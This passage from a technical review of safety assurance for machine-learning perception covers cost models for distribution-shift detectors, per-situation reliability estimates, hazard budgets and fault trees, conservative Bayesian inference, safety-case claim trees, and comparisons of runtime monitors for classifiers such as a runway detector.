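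For the polyps, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues attached a cost to each outcome, based loosely on American medical prices.

| Outcome | Cost per patient |
|---|---|
| The network marks the polyp correctly | $635 |
| An alarm calls in a clinician, and the network would have been wrong | $1,905 |
| An alarm calls in a clinician, and the network would have been right | $1,955 |
| The network fails and nobody notices | $6,735 |

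The highest tolerable risk was set at $1,925, the cost of calling in a clinician every time. Without a detector, the system must be right on at least 79% of images to be worth using at these prices, and it exceeds the limit once about 40% of the images are shifted. With alarms that call in a clinician, it stays below the limit until about 90% are shifted. The estimated cost was close to the true cost for the system with alarms, but for the system without them, the method significantly underestimated the cost when most images were shifted, which is when a warning matters most.

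The study also found that improving the detector saved more money than improving the network by the same amount. That ranking depends on the study's illustrative costs. A hospital where a missed polyp costs more, or a clinician costs less, would have to repeat the calculation.

### Separate estimates for separate situations

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain into situations and estimates how often a component fails in each, rather than grouping fog, snow and a dirty lens into a single category of shifted data. For example, combining rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night gives eight situations. The paper assumes that the chance of failure stays roughly constant within each situation.

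For each situation, CUBICS counts successes r and failures f, and computes an expected success rate E and an uncertainty u:

E = (r + 2a) / (r + f + 2) and u = 2 / (r + f + 2)

The number a is the success rate the engineer assumes before seeing any data, normally 0.5. With no observations, E equals a and u equals 1, and each new observation lowers u. E is the mean of an ordinary Bayesian estimate. The notation comes from subjective logic, a calculus for combining uncertain beliefs.

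A system may be unsure which situation it is in. If it gives rain a probability of 0.8 and dry weather 0.2, CUBICS adds 0.8 of an observed failure to the rain count and 0.2 to the dry count. This is simple, but it ignores the evidence that the failure provides about the weather. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians in clear weather and 20% in fog, and the system gives clear weather a probability of 0.8. By Bayes' rule, a miss then has a 71% chance of having happened in fog, yet CUBICS assigns only 20% of it to fog. If the system always gave clear weather a probability of 0.8, both situations would get the same estimated miss rate of 5.6%.

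The safety case uses the estimates in a contract for each component. The contract's assumptions describe how likely each situation is, and its guarantees give the component's estimated reliability in each. An engineer can use the guarantee for one situation or combine the guarantees for all of them, weighted by how often each situation occurs. In principle, a camera system's guarantees could then support the assumptions of the planning software that uses its output, so engineers would not need a single statistical model of the whole car. Herd and colleagues leave combining components in this way to future work.

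The first test of CUBICS used 5,000 simulated observations in eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates approached the true rates, and uncertainty stayed higher for rare situations. The true situation was always known, so the simulation didn't test the splitting of observations.

The second test used an object detector on validation images from BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 labelled driving scenes. The table gives the results for detecting people.

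| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The overall rate does not show the failure in fog. Combining the situations gives the same 65.3% as the pooled count, but with 21 times the uncertainty, because it includes the uncertainty about rare situations and about how often each situation occurs.

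Herd and colleagues' counts suggest that the detector is poor in fog at dawn or dusk, although they treat this as a case where the detection rate looks adequate and more data are needed. If the 22 people were independent cases, a detector with a true rate of 65% would find five or fewer of them less than once in 10,000 such tests. Several of those people may have appeared in the same image, which would weaken this evidence, but poor detection in fog is still the sensible interpretation.

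Wrong weather labels can hide such a failure. Herd and colleagues moved some of the clear-day results into other situations and found that realistic amounts of mislabelling did not change the ranking of situations. The rates are more sensitive to mislabelling. By the formula above, moving 1% of the clear-day results into fog raises the detection rate there from 25% to 51%. The uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030 in this calculation because the misplaced results count as extra evidence, whereas Herd and colleagues report that uncertainty increases with mislabelling. A few mislabelled images could therefore make a dangerous situation look safer and better tested than it is.

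Ten conditions with two values each already make 1,024 situations, so Herd and colleagues suggest grouping them in a hierarchy.

### Checking whether the old evidence still applies

Updating an error rate requires knowing whether the network was right. A less demanding aim is to estimate whether the assumptions behind an existing safety argument still hold. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose this for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. A mathematical proof shows that the vehicle is safe if six assumptions hold:

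- The vehicle started in a state that the proof covers.
- It moves as the model predicts.
- Its measured distance to an obstacle is accurate within a set limit.
- Its measured position relative to the pipeline is accurate within a set limit.
- It never overlooks an obstacle.
- It never reports an obstacle that isn't there.

The assumption about overlooked obstacles matters only when the vehicle has detected no obstacle, and the assumptions about false reports and obstacle distance matter only when it has detected one. (The printed formula swaps overlooked obstacles and false reports, but the explanation in the text is clear.) A monitor estimates the probability that each relevant assumption holds, and a calculation combines these probabilities into one confidence in the proof. A broken assumption does not always cause an accident, so this confidence is meant as a lower limit on the probability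 that the vehicle is safe.

The follow-up study, *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021), tested several ways of combining the confidences of two monitors. The simplest is to multiply them, so confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. The table shows the average gap between the stated confidence and how often the system stayed safe or reached its goal.

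| Monitor | Simulated car climbing a hill | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.111 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.239 |
| Product of the two | 0.129 | 0.107 |

Multiplying the monitors' confidences helped greatly for the car, but for the underwater vehicle it was hardly better than using the better monitor alone. In the worst confidence band, the product still overstated safety by an average of 18 percentage points in both studies. Squaring the product removed the overstatement for the underwater vehicle, but raised the average gap to 0.239. The theoretical limits on the error also require the assumptions to be independent given the combined confidence, which may not hold if murky water degrades both of the vehicle's sonars at once.

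In their 2025 paper on vision-based systems, Peper and colleagues check whether a system will be safe in a new environment before it goes into service there. They start with an interval Markov decision process and its worst-case risk. They then collect labelled data in the new environment, form a probability distribution over the new rates, and compute how much of it falls inside the model's original ranges. The result is a nested claim, such as 90% confidence that the system is safe with a probability of at least 0.95.

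The robot's joint rate of accepted misses has a 95% range of 2.8% to 3.7%. Suppose engineers test it on 500 collision courses in a second warehouse and find 20 accepted misses, or 4%. With a uniform prior, the chance that the new rate lies in the old range is only about a quarter, so the old bound gives little support. The calculation also penalises improvement, because a new rate of 1% would fall outside the range even though the robot would be safer.

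Peper and colleagues compute this confidence for each state of the system, then recommend the median as the overall figure because some states have too little data. In their experiments, the median separated familiar from changed environments well. But up to half of the states can have lower confidence than the median, and a vehicle may be in one of them at its most dangerous moments. A safety case should probably use the more conservative version, which is the one their theorem covers.

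### A shift that matches none of the old data

Without labels from operation, the event tree updates only the share of shifted inputs. The accuracy in each branch and the detector's own rates still come from old data, and a new kind of shift can make both wrong.

In the worked example, an alarm rate of 20% implied that 12.5% of inputs were shifted, assuming the detector catches 90% of shifted inputs. If it catches only half of a new kind of shift, and 25% of inputs are shifted in this way, it still raises alarms on 20% of all inputs (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75). The formula again gives 12.5%, half the true share, and the error can't be detected from the detector's verdicts alone.

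The branch accuracies can be just as wrong. The polyp network was right on 74% of images from one outside source and 33% from another. Suppose a hospital calibrated the tree on the first source but received images from the second. Even if it knew that exactly half its images were shifted, it would expect an accuracy of 82% when the true figure was 60%.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues accept that the shifted calibration data must represent what the system will encounter, but reply that their best detectors often worked across several kinds of shift and that better detectors exist. They also propose replacing the two categories of correct and incorrect with several levels of expected accuracy, using the detector's score to tell mild shifts from severe ones. This would probably help with the polyps, but the link between score and accuracy would still be estimated from old data, so it needs testing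 for an unfamiliar shift like any other assumption.

Herd and colleagues propose a more direct approach, collecting new outcomes by running a component in shadow mode. The component processes real inputs but has no influence on the vehicle, so its mistakes are harmless. Somebody still has to establish which answers were mistakes, a step their experiment didn't need because its images already had labels. They concede that their method misses situations nobody has thought of, and say that all scenario-based methods share this weakness.

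New labels also take time to outweigh old ones, because CUBICS never discards an observation. If the detection rate on clear days fell from 65% to 40%, the estimate would still be 60% after 1,000 further observations. Herd and colleagues suggest giving older data less weight, which would make the estimate react faster but loosen the bounds, because there would be fewer effective observations.

Ruchkin and colleagues argue that a system can respond to an unfamiliar condition without knowing its new error rate. If confidence in the old assumptions drops, the system can switch to a backup controller or abort the mission. Obtaining the missing labels is then less urgent, provided that a monitor detects the change and the fallback is also safe in the new condition.

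## The case for starting from the hazard

The approaches so far start with a classifier's error rates and work up to the risk of the whole system. Safety engineers usually start with the whole system, establishing what could cause harm and how often the system may let it happen, and then divide that allowance among its parts. They have to do this before anyone can say which error rate to measure or how low it has to be.

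### Which mistakes are dangerous

A hazard analysis can change what counts as a failure. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped car. A tracker keeps a record of the objects that the detector has found, and it drops the stopped car only after nine misses in a row. Five more misses then lead to a crash. The relevant failure is therefore a run of 14 misses, since a single miss is harmless. A miss also counts as hazardous only inside a region of interest in the image. The detector's overall miss rate would combine the hazardous misses with many that endanger nobody.

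Engineers look for dangerous mistakes with structured methods such as the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which began in the chemical industry. A team goes through the connections in a system and asks what would happen if data arrived too late, had the wrong value or never came. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and other assets. A misclassified object could make the vehicle navigate erratically or hit the asset. Their countermeasures include a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects, which is a requirement on an error rate, and a fallback of keeping the maximum safe distance when the vehicle is uncertain.

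The analysis can also help engineers decide which conditions need their own error rates. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) traced the events that could lead a self-parking car to hit a pedestrian. They linked fog, rain, snow and lighting to pedestrian detection, and wet or snow-covered roads to braking. An engineer would therefore split the confusion matrix by fog and test the brakes on wet roads.

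### The hazard of one decision

Once a verifier has given its verdict, harm can arise in two ways. The system may act on an accepted wrong answer, or the verifier may reject the input and the fallback may fail. Adding both up over the true classes gives the hazard per decision:

H = Σₖ πₖ (Jₖ hₖ + Rₖ fₖ)

- πₖ is the share of class k in operation.
- Jₖ is the joint rate of accepted dangerous errors on class k.
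- hₖ is the chance that such an error causes harm.
- Rₖ is the share of class k that the verifier rejects.
- fₖ is the chance that the fallback fails and causes harm.

For the warehouse robot, collision courses make up 25% of encounters and the joint rate of accepted misses is 3.2%. If every accepted miss causes a collision, these misses cause collisions in 0.25 × 3.2% = 0.8% of encounters. The verifier also rejects 55.8% of collision courses. Suppose the robot then asks a remote operator, who wrongly sends it on in 1% of cases. That adds 0.25 × 55.8% × 1% = 0.14%. Clear encounters add nothing because there is no machine to hit, so the total is 0.94%.

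If the sum left out the rejection rate, a designer could reduce the hazard to zero by rejecting every input. The fallback would then make all the decisions, but the safety case would not include its failures.

The equation also shows when a verifier gives the lowest hazard. Suppose the operator is equally reliable on all collision courses, and the robot waits safely after an accepted warning. If the operator fails in less than 7.3% of cases, which is the network's miss rate on accepted collision courses, the robot is safest when it always asks the operator. If the operator fails in more than 11.2% of cases, the network's miss rate on rejected collision courses, the robot is safest when it never asks. The verifier gives the lowest hazard only if the operator's failure rate is between these two figures. With a more reliable operator, the verifier's benefit is fewer calls, since 57% of encounters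 need none.

A fallback can cause harm in the clear class too. A car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. The robot's verifier rejects clear inputs in 29% of all encounters, so if each of these stops had a 1% chance of causing an accident, they would add 0.29 percentage points to the accident rate per encounter. That is twice the contribution from rejected collision courses.

The fallback's failure rate has to be measured on inputs that the verifier rejected. Darkness may both cause the rejection and make the scene hard for the operator to see, so a failure rate measured on ordinary inputs could be far too low.

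To work downwards, the engineer fixes H and solves for the error rate. If the hazard analysis allows 0.5% per decision and the fallback accounts for 0.14%, 0.36% remains for accepted misses. Dividing by the 25% share of collision courses gives a maximum joint rate of 1.4%. The robot's joint rate of 3.2% is more than twice that. A test of a new version with the same 5,621 collision courses could contain at most about 66 accepted misses and still show with 95% confidence that the version meets the limit. Calinescu and colleagues counted 180. A stricter threshold might achieve this, but it would raise the rejection rate and leave less of the 0.5% for misses.

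The equation is a one-step version of the system models described earlier, so people agree on the arithmetic whether they start from the hazard or from measured rates. It is easier for a reviewer to check than those models, but it leaves out what happens over time. A robot that waits and looks again takes the same risk several times before it crosses, so a risk budget for the whole crossing allows less risk per decision.

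### A failure budget for a runway sign detector

Pai (2025) carries out this kind of derivation for an aircraft in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. A camera system detects "No Entry" signs during taxiing and warns the crew when the aircraft approaches a restricted area. Pai's analysis leaves out the system's ability to brake by itself. Pilots are supposed to see the signs anyway, so the warning is extra protection. Safety engineers had therefore classed a failure of the warning as minor, which in civil aviation allows a probability of one in a thousand per flight hour.

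A fault tree divides such an allowance among the parts of a system. The unwanted event is at the top, and gates connect it to the events that could cause it. If any one of several causes is enough, their small probabilities roughly add up. If all of them must occur together, their probabilities multiply, but only if the causes are independent. In Pai's tree, the warning can malfunction because of the cockpit display, the braking controller or other hardware. The controller can malfunction because the network's part of the system fails to confirm a sign.

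In an earlier assessment of the same system, Dmitriev and colleagues allowed 4 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per flight. An average flight passes two signs, so they halved this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, or one missed sign in 5,000.

The next step turns the budget into a requirement on single images. The system has to detect a sign from at most 85 metres away at a speed of 30 knots. At that speed, the aircraft travels about 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the detector. In this time the network processes 12 images, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them. If the network misses the sign in each image independently with probability p, the system fails to confirm it with probability

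Σᵢ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, with i running from 7 to 12

The failure probability equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is 0.124. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, which reduces the failure probability to 5 × 10⁻⁵. If the misses are independent, a network that misses one image in ten can therefore meet a limit of one missed sign in 5,000.

The result depends heavily on the confirmation rule. The table gives the highest permitted miss rate for three versions of the rule, calculated from the same formula.

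| Detections needed in 12 images | Highest miss rate per image |
|---|---|
| 5 | 17% |
| 6 | 12% |
| 7 | 8% |

Dmitriev and colleagues had used a cruder formula to choose a threshold of 5 and a miss rate of up to 0.19. By the formula above, that combination leaves 4 × 10⁻⁴ of signs unconfirmed, twice the halved budget. A lower threshold also makes false warnings more likely. Pai leaves false detections out of the analysis and acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

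Pai also calculates how many test images the developer needs. The measured miss rate should differ from the true one by no more than 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, except with a probability of 0.001. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of the errors, gives

n ≥ ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) = 26,393 images

Pai calls this a pessimistic figure. A normal approximation to the binomial distribution would need only about 7,000.

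One of the derived requirements conflicts with the others. It limits the share of misses in any set of 12 images to 18.7%, which permits two misses but not three. A network that misses each image independently with a probability of 10% would stay well within the safety budget but break this requirement in 11% of sets.

The assumption of independence is the weakest step. Successive images show the same sign in the same light, and Pai concedes that the network's answers to them are not independent. Pai argues that the formula only sets the requirements, and that engineers must verify the system on realistic sequences. But a requirement derived this way can be too lenient. In the extreme case, a network that misses one sign in ten would miss it in all 12 images. Its miss rate per image would still be 0.1, but the system would miss 500 times as many signs as the budget allows. Testing whole encounters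 avoids this problem. By the rule of three, showing that the system meets the budget takes about 15,000 independent encounters without a missed sign.

A fault tree also needs a target probability at the top. Aviation has tables that link severity to probability, but many other fields do not. Dong and colleagues list some principles that regulators use instead. British law requires a risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. Dong and colleagues expect that many learning systems will be compared with average human performance. Each of these principles involves a judgement, so the figures lower in the tree, however precise, are only as well founded as the choice of target.

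### Using confidence from before the test

The budgets above lead to very large tests. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, propose a way to give credit for evidence that the developer already has. Their main measure is the generalisation error, the probability that the network misclassifies a random input from operation. They divide it into three parts:

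- The Bayes error is what remains with the best possible classifier, for example because people disagree about the right label.
- The approximation error arises because the chosen type of network may be unable to represent that classifier.
- The estimation error arises because training may not find the best network of that type.

Work on the data, design and training reduces or estimates these parts. Zhao and colleagues argue that evidence of this work justifies some initial confidence in the network, and that operational data can then strengthen that confidence.

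Bayesian inference is the usual tool for combining the two. It starts from a prior, which is a full probability distribution over the unknown error rate. Few engineers could defend a full distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the error rate is at most 1 in 10,000". It then searches all the priors that fit this statement for the one that gives the least support to the safety claim.

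Suppose the claim is that at most 1 decision in 1,000 is an accepted miss, and the assessor wants to be 95% confident of it. After n decisions without a miss, the worst prior turns out to be a simple one. It puts a probability of 90% on an error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% on a rate just above 1 in 1,000. The confidence in the claim is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

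with θ = 0.9, ε = 0.0001 and b = 0.001. It reaches 95% after 830 decisions, whereas the rule of three asks for about 3,000. With a prior confidence of only 50%, the assessor would need 3,270 decisions, so the prior no longer saves anything.

The saving therefore depends on whether the 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest obtaining it from formal verification. If a tool has proved the network robust around enough labelled examples to cover most of the input space, errors can occur only in the uncovered part, which limits the error rate. The assessor then has to judge how likely it is that the tool works correctly and that nearby inputs share a label. Zhao and colleagues describe making that judgement rigorously as an open challenge. The method also assumes that the network and its surroundings stay the same.

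Their measure, like overall accuracy, fits the hazard view badly. With the shares used in the system model, the robot's network gets 19% of encounters wrong, but only 0.8% of encounters are accepted misses. Zhao and colleagues write that reliability should concern failures that affect safety, and an engineer can apply the same inference to those failures alone.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show why the kind of mistake matters. They study a monitor that allows or blocks a self-driving car's planned movements. The monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a danger, and they measure each as a share of all decisions. As long as the monitor makes no mistakes, an assessor needs the same amount of data whether they count the two kinds separately or together.

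After a single mistake, the result depends heavily on whether the assessor knows which kind of error occurred. If the prior evidence limits only the total error rate, a sceptic could believe that a good monitor might raise false alarms but would never miss a danger. One missed danger would then prove to the sceptic that the monitor is bad, and no later run of successes could restore confidence. An assessor who knows only that "a mistake" occurred would regain confidence after a finite number of successes, and would wrongly regard this as the cautious result.

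Confidence can recover after a mistake if there is evidence that even a good monitor makes each kind of mistake at some tiny rate. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, the monitor makes a mistake after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. It then needs about 10¹³ more to restore confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who ignored the kind of mistake would demand. These figures are worst cases over all permitted priors, and the example uses extremely strict targets. If the records do not show which mistakes occurred, the assessor should calculate the confidence for every possible combination and use the lowest.

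It can be difficult to tell which kind of mistake occurred. When the monitor blocks a movement, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, and a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe reconstructing the missing outcome by simulation, which makes the label depend on the simulator.

Dong and colleagues, several of whom worked on Zhao and colleagues' framework, developed it further. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate the chance of a misclassification in each, and weight each estimate by how often inputs fall into that cell in operation. In their first example, each input is a point in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The method gave an error rate of 0.49%, with an upper confidence bound that also rounds to 0.49%, although the network misclassified 1.8% of the test points. On a second dataset, the upper bound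 was 0.83% and the test error was 8%.

Dong and colleagues attribute the first gap to the network's robustness. But if the test points come from the same distribution as the operational inputs, the test error estimates the quantity the method is supposed to bound. A reviewer should not accept an upper bound that is a tenth of the observed error rate without a good explanation. The example also shows how easily an analysis can lose track of the hazard. Dong and colleagues point out that mistaking a red traffic light for a green one is the critical error, but for brevity they count both kinds of error together.

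### Whether the evidence supports the claim

A budget and a bound still leave a reviewer asking why test results should say anything about the road. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, make this question part of the safety case. They specify the network by a contract of assumptions and guarantees, as CUBICS does. They then mark six points at which the argument needs further support:

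1. The assumptions about the operating conditions and the rest of the system are valid.
2. The guarantees are strong enough for the system to be safe.
3. The training process and the type of network are suitable.
4. The training data are sufficient.
5. The test data are sufficient.
6. The results on the test data support the claimed performance.

The first two points need an analysis of the whole system. A developer who measures error rates perfectly can still fail on the second if those rates allow more accidents than the hazard analysis permits.

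For the test data and results, Burton and colleagues ask whether the test could reveal the relevant faults, whether the sample represents the real inputs, whether the measurement is linked to the required performance, and whether the results extend beyond the sample. They judge ordinary test sets weak on several of these counts, because rare critical cases may be missing and the test data probably share the biases of the training data.

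Burton and colleagues used a pedestrian detector and 383 street images from Munich. They looked for feature maps (groups of neurons that respond to a particular pattern) that were active on the lower part of the body. Ten such maps were active for 80% to 85% of pedestrians. When the researchers covered the lower half of each pedestrian, the maps were active for only 5% to 25%. They conclude that a test set may not reveal a detector's dependence on visible legs.

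That conclusion is plausible, because parked cars often hide people's legs, but the experiment only partly supports it. Burton and colleagues chose the maps for their response to lower bodies, so a weaker response to covered lower bodies is unsurprising. They do not report how many of the covered pedestrians the network missed. A safety case would need a separate miss rate for partly hidden pedestrians.

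### A claim tree for a classifier with a verifier

Safety engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, the supporting claims below it, and the evidence at the bottom. For the robot, the main claim could be that its hazard per decision is at most 0.5% in a particular warehouse. The table lists five supporting claims, using the budget above.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
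|---|---|---|
| The hazard analysis covers the dangerous mistakes, and the budgets add up. | A hazard study and a fault tree | A forgotten hazard, or a shared cause behind events that the tree treats as independent |
| The test data represent the warehouse. | A comparison with recorded encounters, by class and condition | Aisles in which most machines approach from the side |
| The network gives an accepted "clear" on at most 1.4% of collision courses. | A 95% upper bound from data that nobody used for tuning | Successive frames of one encounter counted as separate tests |
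| The verifier in service is the one that the engineers tested. | Records of the network, temperature, threshold and image or sensor processing, and a repeat of a fixed test on the robot itself | A threshold that someone lowered to reduce waiting |
| The fallback fails on at most 1% of rejected collision courses. | Trials on inputs that the verifier rejected | An operator who sees only the same faulty sensor data |

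All five claims must hold, and the third would not hold for the robot as measured. The fourth is easy to overlook. Calinescu and colleagues' rates apply to one pairing of network and verifier, and changing either can alter all of them. Different hardware can have a similar effect. Burton and colleagues warn that a network may come to depend on hidden features of the lenses and filters used in training.

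The fifth claim needs fewer tests than the third but often gets less attention. By the rule of three, about 300 rejected collision courses in which the fallback doesn't fail would support the 1% failure rate. An engineer can collect these cases by running the verifier on simulated encounters and passing the rejected ones to the operator.

### What standards and guidance ask for

In 2019, Burton and colleagues found that existing safety standards gave no accepted methods for evaluating machine learning in safety-critical systems. Several documents now address the subject. Salako and Muhammad summarise those for road vehicles:

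- ISO 26262, in its second edition of 2018, deals with hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. Engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the situation arises and how well people can control it. The rating determines how rigorous the development has to be.
- ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise although nothing is broken, such as a working network that misses a pedestrian.
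- ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adapts and extends both standards for parts of a vehicle that use artificial intelligence.
- UL 4600, which they cite in its 2022 edition, provides a structure for examining the evidence behind the safety claims of autonomous products.

Salako and Muhammad also describe assurance methods that derive performance and robustness requirements for the learned component from the system's safety requirements. AMLAS, from the University of York, is one such method. Like the hazard equation, these methods work from the system down to the component, but the developer still has to find the numbers for each system.

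According to Pai, aviation's established guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software and rely on a rigorous development process, so a budget for a network's mistakes breaks with normal practice. In a concept paper of March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed linking safety objectives to a network's performance. Pai criticizes the paper for not explaining how to get from one to the other. The sign detector example is an attempt to fill that gap. Industry committees in Europe and the United States were also writing guidelines, but had not published them when Pai wrote.

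Neither Salako and Muhammad nor Pai mentions a rule in any of these documents requiring error rates to be split by a verifier's verdict. Their summaries are brief, so anyone writing a safety case should check the current text of the applicable document. The hazard analysis can require the split even where a standard does not. If the robot drives on after an accepted "clear" and calls an operator after a rejection, an overall miss rate of 9.5% is not enough to determine whether the robot meets its budget.

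## Does acceptance reduce the dangerous errors?

A verifier makes a system safer only if it rejects dangerous mistakes, but the warehouse robot's verifier is far better at rejecting harmless ones. The false alarm rate on accepted inputs is a tenth of the rate on rejected inputs, while the miss rate is only about a third lower. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference because most of the test inputs are clear.

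Calinescu and colleagues name two conditions for a verifier to be useful: the network must be more accurate on inputs the verifier accepts, and the verifier must accept inputs often. They assumed the first condition because their verifiers are established techniques, and tested only the second. The checks accepted well over half of the test inputs in every setup except one, the robustness check for drivers, which accepted slightly under half. Their example for the first condition is the network's accuracy on clear inputs, where a mistake delays the robot by only a few seconds.

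A fairer test compares the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejects with the share of right answers it rejects. If the verifier rejects inputs at random, the two shares are equal. On clear inputs, the robot's confidence check rejects 87% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. On collision courses, it rejects 66% of the wrong answers but also 55% of the right ones.

### How a wrong answer passes each check

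Calibration is averaged over all answers, so a calibrated network can be overconfident when it gives one particular answer. The robot's verifier accepts only answers with a confidence of at least 80%, yet more than a third of the accepted warnings are wrong, largely because clear inputs are common in the test set. These errors are on the cautious side, but a network trained on a smaller share of collision courses than occurs in operation could be overconfident about "clear" in the same way.

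A robustness certificate guarantees that a network's answer stays the same for nearby inputs, but that answer can be wrong for all of them. Another reason not to treat the robot's certificate as a separate kind of evidence is that its confidence and robustness checks both put a threshold on the gap between the two logits. With two classes, the confidence check accepts when the gap is at least T × ln 4, and the robustness check accepts when it exceeds (K₁ + K₂) ε, where T, K₁, K₂ and ε are all fixed before the robot starts. The robustness check had the lower threshold in the 2022 preprint, which would explain why no input passed the confidence check and failed the robustness check.

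The miss rate can rise as the gap grows. The preprint's chart implies that it is higher for collision courses that passed both thresholds than for those that passed only the lower one. This is probably because the network reaches high confidence more easily for "clear" than for "collision course". The confidence check accepts 75% of its correct "clear" answers but only 45% of its correct warnings. A collision course with a very large gap is therefore more likely to have been misclassified as clear than one with a smaller gap.

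With three or more classes, the two checks can rank inputs differently. But in the driver study, which had three classes, adding the robustness check to the confidence check made almost no difference. Neither study gives much reason to expect a robustness certificate to catch mistakes that a good confidence score would miss.

Novelty checks fail because familiar inputs can be hard to classify. In a German collection of traffic-sign photographs, all the danger signs are triangles with a red border. The network may confuse one danger sign with another even when the photograph is clear and resembles thousands of training images. Dario and colleagues call such mistakes in-distribution errors. They include adversarial attacks in this group because an attacker can fool the network with changes to an image that a person wouldn't notice.

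### How well confidence predicts mistakes

Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, compared five ways of computing a confidence score:

- the plain softmax output;
- Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network up to 100 times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and averages the results;
- deep ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained networks (seven in the main comparison);
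- learned confidence, an extra output that the network learns during training, when it can ask for hints at a price;
- evidential deep learning, which replaces the softmax with an estimate of how much evidence supports each class.

The remaining error rate is the share of all inputs that get a confident wrong answer, and the remaining accuracy rate is the share that get a confident right one. Both were measured at every possible threshold. Because the denominator is all inputs, a verifier can't look good merely by accepting very few of them.

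Deep ensembles gave the best trade-off on all three image collections. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a confidence threshold could cut the remaining error rate from almost 12% to 2% if the remaining accuracy rate was allowed to fall to 75%. That threshold rejects about 83% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones, which is good evidence that confidence predicts mistakes on ordinary photographs. On handwritten digits, the remaining error rate fell from 0.3% to below 0.1% with little loss of remaining accuracy, though the differences there involved only a handful of images.

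The results also depended on the network. Softmax did surprisingly well with a small six-layer network on traffic signs, but it was much less useful with a deeper network on CIFAR-10, where it was badly overconfident. Monte Carlo dropout showed hardly any uncertainty with the deeper network, whose answers barely varied between runs. A confidence method's results on one network therefore do not carry over to another, so a developer who changes the architecture has to measure again.

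Henne and colleagues motivate their study with the example of a network that confidently classifies a pedestrian as a static object. But they do not report results by class, so a threshold could remove five-sixths of all errors on CIFAR-10 and still leave most of the errors in one class. The robot's counts show that this concern is realistic.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues made the widest comparison of different kinds of check on one task. They tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. An aircraft could work out its position from where the runway appears in the image. They trained the network, a small version of the object detector YOLOv5, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways.

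- The operational domain monitor ignores the image. It checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude lie inside the planned approach, for example within 3 nautical miles of the runway and with no more than 10 degrees of roll.
- The out-of-distribution monitor measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images.
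- The out-of-model-scope monitor looks at the network's logits for each runway it has detected, and rejects the answer if they fall outside the ranges that occurred with correct detections in training.

They count an answer as wrong if the network misses the runway or reports one where there is none. The reported outline must also match the true one closely: the area that the two share has to be at least 70% of the area that they cover together. Three measures then describe a monitor, each as a share of all n test images:

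safety gain = (wrong answers rejected) / n

residual hazard = (wrong answers accepted) / n

availability cost = (right answers rejected) / n

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate without a monitor. The first three columns of figures in the table are from the paper, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
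|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Operational domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| Out-of-distribution | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| Domain and distribution | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 34% |
| Domain and scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 25% |
| Distribution and scope | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 35% | 25% |
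| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

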